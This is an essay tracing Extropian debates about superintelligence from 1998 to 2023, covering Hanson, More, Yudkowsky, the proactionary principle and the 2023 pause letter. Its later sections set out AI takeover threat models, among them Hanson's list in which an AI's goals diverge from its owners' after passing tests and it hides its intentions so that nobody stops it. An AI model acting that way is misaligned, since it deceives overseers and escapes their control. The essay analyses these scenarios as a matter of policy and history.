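# Extropian veterans' criticism of AI doom and pause calls since 2023

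## The Extropians and their early arguments about machine superintelligence, 1988 to 2002

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that formed in California at the end of the 1980s. Transhumanists want people to use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, beginning with ageing and death. The Extropians added a libertarian distrust of central authority and strong optimism. On their email list, programmers, philosophers and economists argued about thinking machines long before most academics took the subject seriously. Some of the people who now warn that AI may kill everyone, and some of their most stubborn critics, did much of their early arguing there.

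The two camps argued again in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several Extropian veterans, above all the philosopher Max More and the economist Robin Hanson, argued against the pause and the alarm behind it. Some of their arguments date from an email debate in September 1998 and an online dialogue in 2002.

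### The movement and its people

"Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with articles by writers including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the science-fiction writer Gregory Benford. More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit that held conferences and managed the movement's publications. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* and *The Subculture*, a history of the scene, both date the founding to 1990. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) gives 1992, but the earlier date has more support. The email list started in 1991, according to More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997). Bostrom thinks the list was perhaps the most important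 thing the Institute did.

A reporter for The Observer (1995) found a crowd of Extropians in an apartment in Culver City, united against "all that doomy stuff about finite resources". In August 1998 the Extropy Institute listed its principles as boundless improvement, self-transformation, self-ownership, optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order grows out of many people's separate choices, as market prices do, with nobody in charge. More later replaced the term with "open society", which sounded less libertarian, but the idea still shapes how he and Hanson think about AI.

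In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to welcome people of all political views and look more respectable to universities. The Extropy Institute's board closed the institute in 2006, judging its mission essentially complete. The World Transhumanist Association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

More was born Max O'Connor, grew up in Bristol and chose his new name as a reminder to keep improving. He edited the magazine, presided over the Institute and wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. He later formulated the proactionary principle, a rule that technologies should be judged with a presumption of freedom to innovate. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer married to More, wrote manifestos of transhumanist art, was the Institute's president by 2005 and later helped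 lead Humanity+. Bell became a law professor. Hanson, then a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, was a regular on the list, as was Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student active in a Swedish transhumanist association. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, belonged to the same circle of debaters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager in the summer of 1998, had no institutional backing and wrote at great length.

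### Machines that design machines

The Extropians argued about superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect one. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in *What is the Singularity?* (1993). He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He named this event the Singularity, borrowing a term for the point at which a mathematical model breaks down.

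In the present-day debate, alignment means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. A training run is the process that produces a modern AI model. For weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit an enormous set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting skills by hand, which is one reason alignment is hard to check. In 1998, Yudkowsky pictured a quite different kind of AI, a program that people would write and that would then rewrite itself.

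### The debate of September 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the Singularity because he felt that conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to test it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that anything drastic would follow at once. He argued that speeding up a human-level mind would not expand its imagination, and that it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to make anyone much smarter. A machine might outpace a single researcher, but a community of researchers gets a similar effect by dividing up the work.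 He thought that reaching intelligence far beyond the human level might take years, decades or even centuries.

He doubted even more that the world would change within days or weeks of a superintelligence appearing, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought computer scientists believed in such rapid change more readily than economists did. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and most of the time it would have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before measured productivity rose much.

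Hanson had worked out the economics three months earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. In his model people use a fraction *s* of the world's capital to make more capital. The return they insist on depends on their impatience (*p*, about 3% a year), their dislike of risk (*a*, about 1), population growth (*n*, then 1.4% a year) and the share of an investment's benefits that the investor gets to keep (*i*, which Hanson set, somewhat arbitrarily, at 50%). The total return *A* that investments must yield, to the investor and everyone else together, is then

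*A* = (*p* − *a* × *n*) / (*i* − *a* × *s*)

With *s* at 34%, Hanson's estimate for 1995, *A* is 10% a year. As *s* approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the return rises steeply, already reaching 160% at 49%. An economy can reach such returns only if technology offers them on even the worst project that gets funded. A major invention in one industry isn't enough, because investors use up most of the extra profit competing for the best opportunities. Bottlenecks would also remain. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, the economy would barely change in the short run, since customers mostly pay for delivery. Extending past trends, Hanson thought fast growth might arrive around 2150.

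The date deserves little weight because it rests on estimates for four years between 1750 and 1995, the first of them drawn from two countries. The model's result also holds only while population growth stays below about twice its 1998 rate. This condition matters a good deal for AI because machine workers that their owners can copy are in effect a population that could grow much faster than that.

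### Yudkowsky against More and Hanson

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called More's doubt about the first step the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that "human-equivalent" is a misleading label, because a program that could match people at everything would also have a computer's speed and precision, and could read and rewrite its own design. He called such a self-improving program a seed AI. Its intelligence depends on its hardware and on how efficiently its code uses that hardware. As it becomes more intelligent, it can write more efficient code, which raises its intelligence again. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the improvement continues, and if not, it stalls. So he expected a long bottleneck followed by a sudden, sharp rise that would pass the human level without stopping there. He conceded to More that all humans sit at roughly the same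 level, which might be a sign of a natural barrier, and that a machine could get stuck at it too, though he thought for ten years at most.

In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy improvements when nothing else had. He wrote that humanity has been making itself more capable for a hundred thousand years, and that this record is the obvious evidence to consult. He drew three lessons from it. People make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as the improvers get smarter. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature does it alone. Big, easy improvements are rare, and most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

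Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that the process is different because a seed AI optimises itself, whereas evolution optimised humans. He still appealed to history, arguing that the rise of the Cro-Magnons was sudden and that AI research had advanced through a handful of big ideas in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". One of his examples was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb.

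Hanson (1998) challenged this argument in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. He argued that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, anyone who read a one-page summary of them would be nearly as good at AI as anyone else, which was plainly not so. Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that progress now depended on collecting masses of small pieces of knowledge. Hanson added that cultures also change themselves, by choosing what to teach their children, and that the Cro-Magnon population did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. He read history as showing jumps in the *rate* of growth. An economy that used to double every fifteen years might start to double every year or two, which would be astonishing, but it would still pass through all the sizes in between, and other people would be growing at the same time.

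Yudkowsky and Hanson had a similar side argument about computer chips. Yudkowsky had sketched a future in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after about four years. Hanson observed that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown greatly without a matching fall in the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sketch to illustrate feedback, not as a forecast.

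By then Hanson and Yudkowsky had reached their most basic disagreement. Hanson asked which growth processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant comparisons, and suggested economies, cities, corporations, animal learning and AI research itself. Yudkowsky replied on 17 September 1998, "None, of course." He reasoned from his own design for a seed AI, and said his theory had advanced far enough to disprove other people's claims but not to prove its own. Hanson suggested using the income a machine could earn as a measurable stand-in for its intelligence.

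I think most readers would say Hanson made the better case in this exchange, if only because his opponent kept appealing to history after ruling out such appeals.

His victory is limited, because every case on his list involves minds that could not copy or edit themselves, so they cannot settle what happens when a mind can. Yudkowsky was describing a program that nobody had built. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued over whether to trust past cases or a model of the new thing throughout their 2008 debate about "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI outgrows the rest of the world. They later published the debate as a book.

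### What a superintelligence would want

Nearly all of this discussion concerned speed. Questions about goals and power came up only occasionally, mostly from the two Swedes. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have whatever values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. Intelligence alone would not make it rebel for a worthier cause. Its sole purpose could be to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a thing. This was an early description of what was later called the alignment problem. Bostrom mentioned the possibility of such a mistake only in passing in 1998, but it became the central danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

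Sandberg asked whether the first owner of a powerful technology could rule everyone else. He reasoned that this would be possible only if no rival technology could stop it and people could not escape it simply by hiding. The owner would also need a lead long enough to detect and prevent every competing project, and the will to use that lead against desperate opponents. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Sandberg thought a single winner in AI was unlikely because AI would also emerge among competing groups and early prototypes. Critics of AI doom still use this argument. Vinge, who was less comfortable, expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer. He feared that two states racing for superintelligence might take chances that ended in extinction.

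### More and Kurzweil, 2002

More returned to the surge in a dialogue with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster of exponential progress. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he distinguished three meanings of "singularity". The first was a prediction horizon, a date beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The second, which he associated with Moravec, was a runaway of superintelligent machines in which humans have no guaranteed place. The third, which he expected, was the surge, a very rapid but continuous change in which people become more than human in stages and at different times. He granted that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible", but thought superintelligence was more likely to grow out of computer networks and their users, or out of people joining themselves ever more closely to machines.

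His reasons for expecting delay were now more concrete. He advised companies on change, and he had repeatedly seen projects to install customer-management software fail even though the software was sound. They failed because the companies planned badly and did not change their procedures or staff incentives. Programming tools were also improving slowly. He argued that different parts of technology and society advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster".

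Kurzweil agreed that parts of society advance at different rates but denied that the slow ones hold back the fast ones. He argued that farmers who plough with oxen had not delayed Intel, that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the long-run trends, and that people were adopting each new technology sooner than the last.

He also showed that a small change in assumptions can turn exponential growth into a mathematical singularity. He assumed that knowledge of how to build computers grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially but never become infinite. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because spending on computers grows along with their quality, both reach infinity at a definite date. Max More found the trend analysis compelling but did not accept that the outcome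 was inevitable, because the formulas describe the invention of technology and leave out the people who have to put it to use.

Even so, More's and Kurzweil's forecasts were close. More placed the transition between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century, and Kurzweil said 2045. More admitted that he had no way to model his brakes, which might delay the transition by two years or twenty. He also hoped to be wrong, because the sooner it came, "the sooner we will conquer aging and death." At this stage, their disagreement over the surge was about timing, and both wanted superintelligence soon. More's 2025 essays rely much more heavily on the same brakes.

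Other parts of the later case also appear here. Max More worried that the Singularity would attract people who wanted a "Future Rapture", a sudden salvation that required no effort from them. He was criticizing enthusiasts, but after 2023 he directed a similar suspicion at people who expected catastrophe. He also counted the victims of blocked progress, such as patients who die because religious conservatives have held up stem-cell research. In April 2000, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, urged people to give up dangerous work in robotics (including intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology. More replied with "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". In the exchanges of 1998 and 2002, neither he nor Hanson gave a detailed account of how people might live safely beside machines that they did not control. The exchanges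 also did not draw on the record of past technology scares, which the veterans later cite as evidence.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

In 1998 Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of halting AI, wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible. He declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and had "Singularity 2005" printed on T-shirts as a target date. He reasoned that a far more intelligent mind would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it, so programmers should not try to impose goals of their own. But in the same message of 17 September in which he refused all analogies, he listed the obliteration of humanity by a superintelligence among the things his theory could not rule out.

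A year later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how organisations like the Extropy Institute had found their founders, funders and volunteers. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence. Over the next few years he stopped believing that intelligence brings goodness, and came to think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. By 2023 he was calling for a worldwide stop to large training runs. He still expected, as in 1998, a machine that would improve itself and leave everyone behind, but he had changed his mind about what it would do to people. More and Hanson had never believed in such a machine, so this change gave them little reason to join him.

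## The proactionary principle, 2004 to 2013

While Yudkowsky was changing his mind about superintelligence, Max More was arguing about stem cells and modified crops. His opponents appealed to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. More wrote the proactionary principle to replace it. Under his principle, people are presumed free to innovate, and they must weigh the losses from restricting a technology as well as the harms of the technology itself. He had medicine and farming in mind at first, and in 2023 he applied the principle to AI.

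### Origin in the biotechnology disputes

The argument was mostly about medicine in the United States and food in Britain. The President's Council on Bioethics, under the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass, had published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on the dangers of using medicine to enhance healthy people. Butterflies and Wheels' *The precautionary principle* quotes a spokesperson for the British bird charity RSPB, who told a newspaper in June 2003 that people unsure what genetically modified crops would do should wait for more evidence.

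Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) announced a two-week online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, to answer *Beyond Therapy* and the use of the precautionary principle against biotechnology. Natasha Vita-More chaired it, and the keynote participants included Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. More then wrote a reply to the precautionary principle. Its first published version, *The Proactionary Principle*, is labeled "Version 1.0: Draft for public comment" and contains seven rules. By May 2004, Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer healthy lives, was recommending it to readers in a post also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (2004).

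The same month, in *Caution and the Way Forward*, More (2004) attributed the views of Kass, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the more extreme precautionists to a "deep metaphysical and existential anxiety". This may be true of them, but it has no bearing on whether what they feared would happen. The proactionary principle is more useful than this diagnosis because it gives both sides a procedure to follow.

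### The ten rules, applied to a new crop

More's *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008) has the fullest list. To illustrate how it works with an invented case, suppose a company has spliced a gene into rice to make it resist an insect pest, and a government must decide whether farmers may grow it. Critics fear that the rice will cause allergies and that the gene will spread into wild rice.

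1. *Guard the Freedom to Innovate.* The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict the technology. The company does not have to prove its rice harmless. The critics have to make a case against it.

2. *Use Best Objective Methods.* Officials follow an explicit procedure, use well-tested forecasting methods and publish how they reached their forecasts. They choose experts with no stake in the result and have someone argue the opposite case. They would judge the allergy risk by laboratory tests on the new protein and ignore how alarming the rice sounds.

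3. *Be Comprehensive.* They compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count indirect effects and lost benefits. If farmers can't plant the rice they will go on spraying insecticide, so the harm from spraying counts as a cost of the ban.

4. *Embrace Input.* Everyone the decision affects, or a legitimate representative, gets a hearing. That includes the farmers who want the rice, their organic neighbours and the people who will eat it.

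5. *Simplify.* The procedure should be no more complex than the other rules need. A trivial variant of a strain that officials have already approved should not have to go through everything again.

6. *Prioritize and Triage.* In choosing which side effects to tackle, officials put human health before purely environmental harm, immediate threats before remote ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones. They also put likely harms before unlikely ones, and irreversible or lasting harms before passing ones. Allergies come first. The spread of the gene is harder to place, because it is uncertain and mainly environmental but perhaps impossible to undo.

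7. *Apply Measures Proportionally.* Officials consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". If the technology also has benefits, they discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. Any restriction should be as narrow as will work. For the wild rice this might mean a buffer strip around the fields, and not a national ban.

8. *Respect Diversity in Values.* People weigh the same goods differently, so where possible they should make their own trade-offs. A label lets a worried shopper buy something else.

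9. *Treat Symmetrically.* Risks from technology get the same treatment as risks from nature. More (2010), in a series of posts called "The Perils of Precaution", also compared old technology with new. Plant breeders have long used radiation or toxic chemicals to cause random mutations, and have brought between one and two thousand of the resulting varieties to market with hardly any regulation. He argued that splicing in a chosen gene is more precise, yet regulators treat it far more harshly.

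10. *Revisit and Refresh.* The decision comes with a trigger for reviewing it, late enough for conditions to have changed but soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action". After five harvests, say, officials would compare allergy cases, insecticide use and the state of the wild rice with what they had forecast.

The rice would probably get a licence that required allergy tests, labels and buffer strips. Someone who disliked that outcome could still accept most of the procedure. They would mainly dispute the first rule, which determines which side prevails when there is little evidence, and the word "significant" in the seventh, for which More gives no threshold.

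### What changed between 2004 and 2013

The seven rules of 2004 are mostly about how officials should judge a proposed restriction. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), version 1.2 of the text, turned them into a more general method for making decisions, with new rules on objectivity, openness, simplicity and review. It gives the number of component principles as nine but lists ten. In November, More (2005) sent the Extropians' email list an "almost-final version" of *The Proactionary Principle*, in which he merged two overlapping rules about priorities and added the one about people's different values.

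Some smaller changes in the 2008 text had larger consequences. In it, More removed a clause that put humans "and other intelligent life" ahead of other species. He also added the requirement that restrictions be narrow and the deadline for reviewing them. The 2005 version let officials wait to review a restriction until conditions might have changed, which could have been too late to correct a mistake.

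More's chapter in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) condenses the ten rules into five "Pro-Actions". They call for objective and thorough assessment, ranking of natural and human-caused risks, openness to many views, restrictions and compensation in proportion to the harm, and later review. The preamble now states the burden of proof, which still falls on whoever proposes a restriction. The main addition is a liability rule that whoever causes harm should pay for it quickly. If the rice did make people ill, the company would have to compensate them.

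He also added a warning that the greater the uncertainty, the less justification there is for major policy changes, and he removed the review deadline that was in the 2008 version. The last Pro-Action recommends keeping records of forecasts and tracking a technology in use, continuously in some cases, but does not require a review while correction is still possible. More may have intended continuous tracking to cover this, but the explicit deadline was a better safeguard, especially against a harm that grows slowly and then becomes permanent.

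### Weak and strong precaution

The term "precautionary principle" has several different meanings. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations agreement. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris published a third wording in *Nature* in 1999.

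| Version | Harm that counts | Evidence | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Full certainty not needed | Cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Full certainty not needed | "Precautionary measures" of no stated kind | On the innovator |
| Holm and Harris, 1999 | Serious or irreversible harm | A weak causal link is enough, even if harm is unlikely | Measures that prevent the possibility of harm | Not stated |
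| Proactionary principle, 2008 | Harm both probable and severe | Best available science and forecasts | Narrow, proportionate measures | On whoever would restrict |

More's chapter opens its case with a wording of the precautionary principle from Holm and Harris that he calls well known. But Holm and Harris opposed the principle, and Spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) notes that the wording comes from their critique. It suits More's best-known argument, that precaution would have blocked aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin (which is toxic to guinea pigs), because a rule requiring the removal of every possibility of harm might well have blocked them. The argument is much weaker against the Rio wording, and not decisive against the Wingspread wording, under which a precautionary measure could be a warning on the packet.

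More also quotes Wingspread without its ending and then objects that it does not call for a balanced or comprehensive assessment. The full text, SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, requires the process to be open, to include the people affected and to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Those requirements are close to More's own third and fourth rules. He is right that Wingspread does not mention the benefits of a technology or the costs of banning it.

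In his 2004 draft, More conceded that the precautionary principle had weak and strong versions but called all of them inadequate. By 2013, though, he was saying that nobody needs full scientific certainty before acting against a risk, which is most of the Rio version. Supporters of the Rio version and of the proactionary principle could agree about the rice, including the buffer strips, but they would still differ over how much attention to give a danger that nobody has yet observed.

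The strong version has defenders. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) proposed replacing the main American law on toxic chemicals with a licensing system in which manufacturers would have to show that their products pose no significant risk. The Wingspread participants also put the burden on the innovator, as do drug regulators when they require a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. This is a mainstream position, and More's first rule directly contradicts it. More's 2004 draft also attacked, without naming a source, a formula that would forbid any new technology until science had proved it entirely harmless. Neither Sachs, who does not ask that all risk be eliminated, nor the Wingspread participants defend that formula.

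Sachs was answering the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because inaction carries risks too and anyone applying the principle consistently would have to forbid everything. More makes the same point as a paradox, arguing that the precautionary principle is itself dangerous, so precaution requires banning it.

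The objection is a good reason to count risks on both sides, but it doesn't show that the burden of proof should fall on the people who want restrictions. More accuses precautionists of biasing the decision against new technology, but putting the burden there biases it in favor. He defends his choice with the record of past innovation, which has been very good for people on the whole, and with the claim that people learn mostly by trying things.

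### When nobody survives the error

More wrote in his 2004 draft that being proactive means "not only anticipating before acting, but *learning by acting*". In 2010 he gave the example of a patient's death in 1999 in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He wrote that American regulators' cautious response set the whole field back by years, and that they could have improved informed consent and added safeguards without halting research.

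Two years before the Vital Progress Summit, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) described dangers that people cannot learn to handle by trial and error. It defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People became reasonably good at handling fires, epidemics and car accidents because these happened many times and left survivors who changed their habits, but nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards. Bostrom concluded that people must take a "proactive approach", meaning foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its costs. In 2004, Max More used a similar word, "proactionary", for a principle that puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes such action.

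More's sixth rule gives irreversible harm priority over temporary harm, and his seventh allows no discount for harm that people could not adapt to, such as their own deaths. But the sixth rule also gives priority to threats that are immediate, proven and likely. Extinction caused by a new technology would be irreversible, but before it happened the threat would be unproven and usually remote and uncertain. More doesn't say whether irreversibility should outweigh those other considerations.

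His instruction to prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value" might settle it. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, eighty times the 100,000 expected from a 10% chance of killing one million. The seventh rule, however, allows restrictions only when the probability is significant in its own right. An official who thought 0.1% too small would dismiss the first danger regardless of its size, and might restrict the second.

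More praised the common law as more balanced than the precautionary principle, and it handles this case better than his own threshold does. Stephen Gordon, a commenter on Fight Aging!, brought up the formula of the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The formula has no minimum for *P*, so a large enough loss can justify an expensive precaution against an unlikely event. The common law's other tool, making people pay for the damage they cause, fails here because nobody would be left to sue or pay. The restitution that More added in 2013 fails for the same reason.

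Setting *P* is still very hard for something that has never happened, and a principle that let any imagined catastrophe justify any restriction would be as bad as More says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a narrower rule from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under this rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when four conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could end unacceptably, and the threat is realistic. More could accept the rule but deny that the second condition holds, because he cares a great deal about using technology to end ageing.

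He did discuss extinction in 2013, listing superintelligent AI, self-replicating nanomachines and engineered viruses as possible causes. He recommended discussing such risks without becoming obsessed with them. He mainly argued that stopping progress is itself risky, because asteroids and natural plagues would remain, and if some group is going to build a superbug, everyone else needs faster ways to detect and defeat it.

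This argument is strong against halting technology in general, which Bostrom hadn't proposed, but weaker against holding back one dangerous technology while work on defences continues. Defences can also fail to keep up with threats. Bostrom cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones.

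The sociologist Steve Fuller, who shares More's preference for a proactionary attitude, attacked Bostrom's premise. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argued that people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would annihilate all of humanity, and that they can recover from the errors they do make. The problem disappears if he is right, but a rule for judging new technologies can't assume that none of them will ever be that powerful.

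More has a better defence in the remark that limited experiments may be preferable to prohibition, since people can often learn from an error while it is still small. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) recounts how six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill in March 2006 after taking a new antibody, TGN1412. The result was terrible for them, but a small first trial limits how many people a dangerous drug can harm. Engineered rice can likewise start in a greenhouse. Even a technology that could kill everyone might be manageable this way, if its dangers show up in the small trial and people can contain them.

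For AI, this depends on how quickly the systems improve and whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. In the surge that More had expected since 1998, people would have years to notice and correct faults. If one AI suddenly outgrew everyone else, as Yudkowsky expected, people might have no chance to recover from the first serious failure. None of the ten rules helps to decide between these forecasts.

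## The 2023 pause letter and Hanson's doubts about a runaway AI

In the spring of 2023, how suddenly AI would improve became a policy question. Between late March and the end of May, people worried about AI made three public appeals. The appeals were for quite different things, so an argument against one may not apply to the others, though critics and supporters have often lumped them together.

### What the appeals asked for

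The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent audits, to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, the reverse of Max More's first rule. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

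The letter doesn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the computation used in a training run, but gave no figure. It also admitted that the new regulators and audits it wanted would take longer than six months. The dangers raised in the letter, none of which requires a sudden leap in one machine's abilities, range from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

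Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) called the six-month pause better than nothing but thought the letter asked "for too little" to solve the problem. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent such runs. He also pointed out, as Bostrom had in 2002, that nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards.

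The appeal of 30 May was a single sentence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it while their companies kept training models. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it easier for people to voice such concerns.

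Hanson published his best-known reply to the alarm on 3 March, before any of these appeals. He was answering people on Twitter who thought that releasing ChatGPT had been reckless and that governments should slow or stop AI until researchers could control it. He argued mainly against the idea of a sudden leap, so his argument applies most directly to Yudkowsky's article, less to the letter, and hardly at all to the one-sentence statement, whose signatories could believe in almost any route to extinction.

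### Hanson's forecast

Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk, Again*, expected AI to change the world enormously. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If the historical pattern continues, he wrote, the economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade some time in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. Another transition, to even faster growth, might follow within a year or two.

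The pattern is the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, each of which led to much faster growth. Hanson thought AI was the most likely cause of the next jump, perhaps as "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains. He added that a fully automated factory can already double in a few months. But three past transitions are very few from which to estimate the size and length of a fourth, and the decade in particular matters a lot to his later argument.

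He then argued that people already have trouble controlling large organisations, which he regarded as superintelligences of a sort. Their leaders use their positions to take extra gains, which economists call rents, at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, but competition keeps these rents tolerable. Biological humans might find AI ventures harder to control, since humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs and culturally more distant from them. But even if rents doubled or quadrupled, Hanson thought, people could still grow richer in a booming economy. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thought humanity as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world.

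Hanson thought owners should still try to control their AIs, but he doubted that they could learn much about how to do it before the systems existed, just as nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He had already said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, that people would understand the problem better later and that resources spent on it now had other uses. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite view when he released the extinction statement, saying it was not too early to set up institutions and guardrails. Hanson preferred to save the resources or improve the control of existing organisations, for example with markets where people bet on the results of decisions.

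### What foom would require

All this assumes that each AI venture remains small beside the rest of the world. Hanson knew that the people he was answering rejected this, and he set out what he thought their scenario needed:

1. One small AI venture finds a single innovation so powerful that the venture grows from a tiny part of the world economy to something stronger than everyone else combined, other AIs included.
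2. It keeps its competitors from using the innovation while this happens.
3. The resulting system is far smarter than its rivals in almost every area that matters.
4. It can coordinate its own internal workings, which have suddenly become enormous.
5. It is an agent with goals and plans of its own and not merely a tool.
6. Its behaviour fitted its owners' goals in earlier tests but afterwards has almost nothing to do with them.
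7. Nobody notices and stops it in time, because the change is too fast or because the system has hidden its intentions.

Hanson gave no probabilities for the seven assumptions, but their number matters. If each has an even chance of being true and none affects the others, the chance that all are true is (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%.

The assumptions affect one another, however. A system that had outgrown the whole world would probably be good at managing itself and keeping secrets. If the first assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each of the other six is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true is 0.5 × 0.9^6, or about 27%. Counting assumptions is therefore of little use without knowing how likely the leap in ability is. The assumptions about goals and failed tests depend less on the leap, because it does not by itself explain why nobody noticed bad goals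 beforehand.

Hanson thought the leap very unlikely because nothing like it had happened before. He granted that a single innovation might have caused each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and he argued that in each case a large part of the relevant world sped up together. That description fits industry well and farming fairly well, but it fits humans badly, because they spread from a small population while every other human species disappeared.

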